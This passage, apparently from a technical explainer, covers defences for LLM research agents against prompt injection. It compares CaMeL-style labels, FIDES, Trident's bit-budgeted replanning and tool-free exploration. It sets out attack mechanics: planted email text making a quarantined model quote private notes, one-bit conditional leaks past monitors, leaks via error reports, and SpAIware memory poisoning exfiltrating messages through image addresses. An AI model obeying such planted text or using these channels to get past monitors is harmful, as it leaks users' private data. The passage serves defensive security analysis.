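In the simplest version, the values have no labels, and the plan sends the quarantined model's reply to the attacker. If the email contains an instruction for that model to quote the notes, the reply will include them. This leaks the secret even though the planner never received the instruction and made no extra tool call.

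With CaMeL-style labels, the reply counts as private because the notes went into it, so a monitor blocks it. Dongol proved that this plan is then secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks legitimate replies, so the manager can't answer anyone. A plan that drafted the reply from the email alone would avoid this problem, since nothing private would go into the reply. Even with the monitor, the notes leak if the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, for example in an error report.

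In the third version, the plan sends one of two fixed messages, such as "yes" or "no", depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are public, so they pass the check. A planted instruction can make the model answer "yes" only if the notes mention a sale. Each run reveals only one bit, but that is enough to give the attacker the whole secret, which is whether there is a sale.

CaMeL's strict mode should close this gap, because it also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol left it for future work. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see its sequence of tool calls may be able to infer a little about private data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out a related weakness in an earlier system, *f*-secure, which has a formal security proof but in practice lets indirect flows affect its plans.

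The analysis covers only leaks, so a question-answering agent that gives a wrong answer without revealing anything still counts as secure. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The three dual-model verdicts therefore illustrate how private data can escape, but they don't show that a system that searches repeatedly is secure.

### Why research resists a fixed plan

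Someone can write the Norvik program in advance because the question determines its three steps. The steps for answering "Which heart pump should our hospital buy?" depend on what the researcher finds. A recall notice in the third document might lead the researcher to spend the rest of the day investigating it, and no plan written beforehand would contain that search. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixing the plan can protect actions such as sending the report but not the direction of the research.

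A developer can still choose how much of the plan to leave open. The table compares a template with typed slots, a planner that can revise its plan within limits, and free exploration in a session without private data or tools that could do harm. In this comparison, the first two have access to private files and use labels like those in FIDES.

| What planted text can still do | Template with typed slots | Limited replanning | Free exploration |
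|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a false name or date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the next step | Only where the template branches | Only from a list of options | Yes |
| Start a search for an invented subject | Only if a slot accepts free text | Only if an option allows it | Yes |
| Waste searches | Up to the template's length | Up to the step limit | Up to any limit on the session |
| Reveal private files | One bit or so at each branch | A few bits at each choice | No |

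### Templates with typed slots

A template makes the Norvik program reusable. The developer writes a set of common patterns, such as following a chain of facts or comparing several products on the same criteria, and the planner picks one using only the user's question. Each slot has a type, so `maker` must be a company and `city` must be a city. If the types are fixed lists, as in the narrow answer formats described earlier, a slot can't carry a command.

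Like provenance tagging, the labels can also show which website a bridge entity came from. The final answer's list of writers includes both the site that named the maker and the site with the founder's biography, so the system can cite both.

### Limited replanning

Trident lets the planner change its plan without reading any untrusted text. A model with no tools reads the documents and answers the planner's questions. The planner sees an answer only if it comes from a finite set, such as yes or no, and the number of bits the answer can carry counts against a budget. Free text stays hidden in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool if the policy allows it. A third model writes the policies without seeing the documents or the planner's requests.

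If the budget is $\beta$ bits for answers and $\sigma$ bits for messages about whether a step succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different runs, when the user's input and the models' random choices stay the same.

This suits the Norvik question quite well. After the first search, the planner could branch on whether the pages name one maker, several or none, which uses $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. If they name one, the planner searches for that company's founder without reading the company's name. If they name several, it can check a company register first, which the fixed program couldn't do. Five choices, each among four possible next steps, would use 10 bits and allow at most 1,024 different runs.

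Real tasks use much more. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for success messages, depending on the model, and 24 bits allow about 17 million possible runs. The number of possible runs also doesn't measure how bad the worst one is. In the main tests, the budgets were too large to have any effect, so the protection came from hiding text, enforcing policies and asking the user. Replaying the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits lowered attack success only from 4.1% to 3.1%, and lowered task completion from 54.2% to 49.0%.

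User approval helped more. No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES with approvals when the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident (75% against 64%), but its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs, and after that only the user could stop an attack. Approval is also less useful for answers than for payments, because a person can recognise an unfamiliar bank account, but someone who asks who makes a pump can't be expected to spot the wrong company.

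The hardest tasks for Trident were those where the actions to take depend on the text. Under attack, it completed 22% to 41% of these, depending on the model. Open-ended research is more like these tasks than like the Norvik question. Trident also doesn't check whether an answer is true, prevent misleading summaries or limit what its actions reveal about private data.

Agenda seeding could still work if the planner's options are broad enough. The planner can't read the words "flow recovery index", but an option to look up any measure that a buying guide recommends would still put that phrase into a search. A fixed list of criteria would prevent this but might leave out a genuine criterion.

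### Free exploration with nothing to steal

For open-ended questions, the developer can let the agent choose each step based on what it has read, but withhold anything an attacker might want to steal or misuse. The agent gets the user's question and a web search tool with a limit on searches, but no private files, email or ability to change anything. If its report contains an image that loads automatically, as in EchoLeak, loading it can leak only the question and the research.

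Timing matters if the same agent has private data or tools at other times. Dongol proved that an agent doesn't leak through planted commands if, at the first untrusted read, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool those commands could call. The proof assumes that each command makes a single call and that the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to obey. If the monitor withdraws the tools later, a planted command can use them in the meantime. If it returns them while the old text is still in the model's context, the agent can leak again, so the system has to start a new session first.

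A new session protects against an earlier injection only if it loads nothing from the old session. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT that Dongol also models, a web page made the assistant save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the assistant loaded the instruction and sent the user's messages to the attacker through image addresses. Saved notes and finished reports therefore need the same untrusted label as the pages they came from.

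The hospital may still want to compare the results with its own budget and patient records. It could search the web first and the private files afterwards, as described earlier. To keep planted commands out of the private phase, a quarantined model would reduce the report to a shortlist of pumps from an official register, and only the shortlist would go to the fixed plan that reads the private files. Planted text could still get the attacker's pump onto the shortlist, if the pump is in the register, or keep a better one off it.
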